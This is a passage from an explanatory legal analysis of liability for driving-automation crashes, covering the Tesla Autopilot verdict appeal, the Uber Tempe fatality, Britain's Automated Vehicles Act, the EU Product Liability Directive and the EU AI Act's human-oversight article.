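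The Chamber compares Autopilot to a seat belt, which may also embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting everyone else. The comparison assumes what the parties dispute. Unlike a seat belt, Autopilot does the steering that would otherwise keep a driver's attention on the road. If it creates a new risk of inattention, a maker that chooses to sell it should have to address that risk. A company has no duty to sell chainsaws, but if it sells one without a guard, it can't defend itself by saying that handsaws don't have guards.

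The Chamber's worry about incentives deserves more weight for emergency braking, which prevents about half of all crashes into the vehicle ahead. If courts held carmakers liable for every crash the system failed to prevent, some carmakers might install it only where the law required it. The worry deserves less weight for automatic steering used on a road Tesla had not intended it for.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that liability does not conflict with innovation and gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A manufacturers' association sided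 with Tesla, arguing that the verdict improperly punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

Both associations have an interest in the answer, and neither position settles how a rule would change what companies build. Tesla would have a reason to improve its lockouts if it had to pay for letting a driver clear 23 of them. If it had to pay whenever a driver was reckless, it would have a reason to sell less automation. The Eleventh Circuit could uphold the verdict because Tesla let the driver clear the lockouts, without making Tesla liable whenever a driver is reckless.

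The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### How much Tesla might have to pay

Punitive damages make up most of the money at stake. In Florida they require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the state's courts compare to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group that supports Tesla, argues that this standard is hard to reconcile with strict liability, under which a company can be liable without having done anything wrong. It says punitive damages are inappropriate when a carmaker has complied with industry standards, has tried to reduce the risks and was not mainly responsible for the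 injury.

Before the trial, the plaintiffs had argued that Tesla knew as early as 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot. After a fatal crash that year, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions for which they were designed and monitor drivers more effectively. Tesla did not respond. This is good evidence that the risk was foreseeable, but weaker evidence of conduct close to manslaughter, especially since most of the industry had not adopted geofencing either.

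Tesla's best precedent is *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 rejected a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court relied on Autopilot's compliance with industry standards and Tesla's repeated warnings. Federal judges applying Florida law normally have to follow such decisions unless they have reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. The punitive award therefore looks more vulnerable than the finding that Tesla was liable.

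The parties also disagree about the limit on punitive damages. Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom used the full $129 million, which puts the cap at $387 million, far above what the jury awarded. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that she should have used only Tesla's share. Otherwise, it says, a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla says the U.S. Constitution sets an even lower limit, equal to its share of the compensatory damages.

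The table gives the total Tesla would owe under each outcome, excluding interest and assuming the appeals court doesn't change the compensation.

| If the Eleventh Circuit | Tesla owes |
|---|---|
| Upholds the whole award | $242.57 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| Limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| Strikes out punitive damages | $42.57 million |
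| Finds Tesla not liable | Nothing |

### Uber's test car in Tempe

No jury divided the responsibility for the crash of Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car did not alert Vasquez during that second.

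Uber's converted Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its self-driving software was in control so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that Uber had disabled a backup that would probably have saved her.

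Under the counterfactual test, switching off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking and Vasquez's failure to watch the road were both causes of Herzberg's death. Uber could still defend switching off the braking in principle, because two systems that brake independently can cause a wrong intervention. But after removing one backup, Uber relied almost entirely on Vasquez to supervise a car that rarely required her to intervene, and it had no adequate way to check that she was watching.

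The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's safety culture. Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing were also contributing factors. The NTSB had likewise named operator error as the probable cause and organisational failings as contributing factors in the crash of Asiana flight 214.

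The legal outcomes for Uber and Vasquez differed much more. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

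This outcome partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was the only one to face a criminal court, but she had neglected a job that she could have done, and Uber paid compensation. Prosecutors can more easily prove that one person looked at a phone than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime, so they tend to pursue the operator first. Civil claimants tend to pursue the company first because it has the money.

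### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Courts decide such cases years after a crash, while legislators can settle in advance who answers for the driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. The government authorises each model, and a company, usually the maker or the software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity.

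The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, so she has committed no offence if it runs a red light. The car can issue a transition demand, which must give her enough time to take over. If she hasn't responded when that time runs out, she becomes responsible for the driving again.

Responsibility for a missed intervention therefore depends on whether the car alerted the user. If it drives towards a pedestrian without doing so, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The victim doesn't have to prove any of this to be compensated. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays people hurt while the car is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

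Under this arrangement, the user doesn't have to notice a silent failure, so they aren't blamed for failing at something people do badly. A car like McGee's would not qualify, because its driver has to watch the road. He would have been responsible for the crash in Britain as in Florida, and his victims could have sued Tesla only under the ordinary law on defective products. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which is relevant to what McGee believed.

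The Act's main strength is its clear line between driving and not driving, but it offers little help to supervisors of partial automation, who are far more common. The British government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software as well as physical goods. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the American consumer-expectation test.

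If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose when deciding whether the product is defective. A victim could use this against the maker of a forklift radar that gave no warning. But not every missed intervention is a defect, because the court also considers the instructions, the foreseeable uses and everything else that affects what people are entitled to expect. A maker that had clearly said its radar catches nine errors in ten could argue that nobody was entitled to expect it to catch every error.

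The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida law. If a defect and another person's act or omission together cause an injury, the other person's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. Suppose a crash like McGee's happened in Europe with a new car, and a court found the car defective. The maker would owe the bystanders full compensation rather than a third of it, and would then have to seek the driver's share from him under national law. If the driver sued, the court could reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault.

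That is a clear improvement for the victims. The maker bears the risk that a careless driver can't pay, and it can spread the cost over all its customers. It may fairly complain that it has to pay first for somebody else's recklessness. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so the maker would probably face a much smaller total than Tesla does.

Victims also get help proving their claims. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. That could matter when only the maker understands why a car detected a person and didn't brake. A maker that still controls its product's software can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared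 after the sale if an update caused the defect or the lack of a safety update left it in place.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, notice malfunctions, and override and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

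The duties therefore fall on the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it, and either can be fined for breaching them. Article 14 doesn't make the supervisor liable for a missed intervention or entitle the victim to compensation. Courts still decide under national law whether the supervisor or the employer was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

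Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules. As adopted in 2024, it can apply to AI that performs a safety function in industrial machinery, such as a self-driving forklift. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, the article does not yet bind the maker of a forklift sold in December 2026.

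Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it could help an injured worker indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a self-driving forklift gave its supervisor no usable way to notice a failure in time, the worker could argue that it violated Article 14 and should be presumed defective. The maker would then have to rebut that presumption, and showing that a supervisor had a stop button would not be enough.
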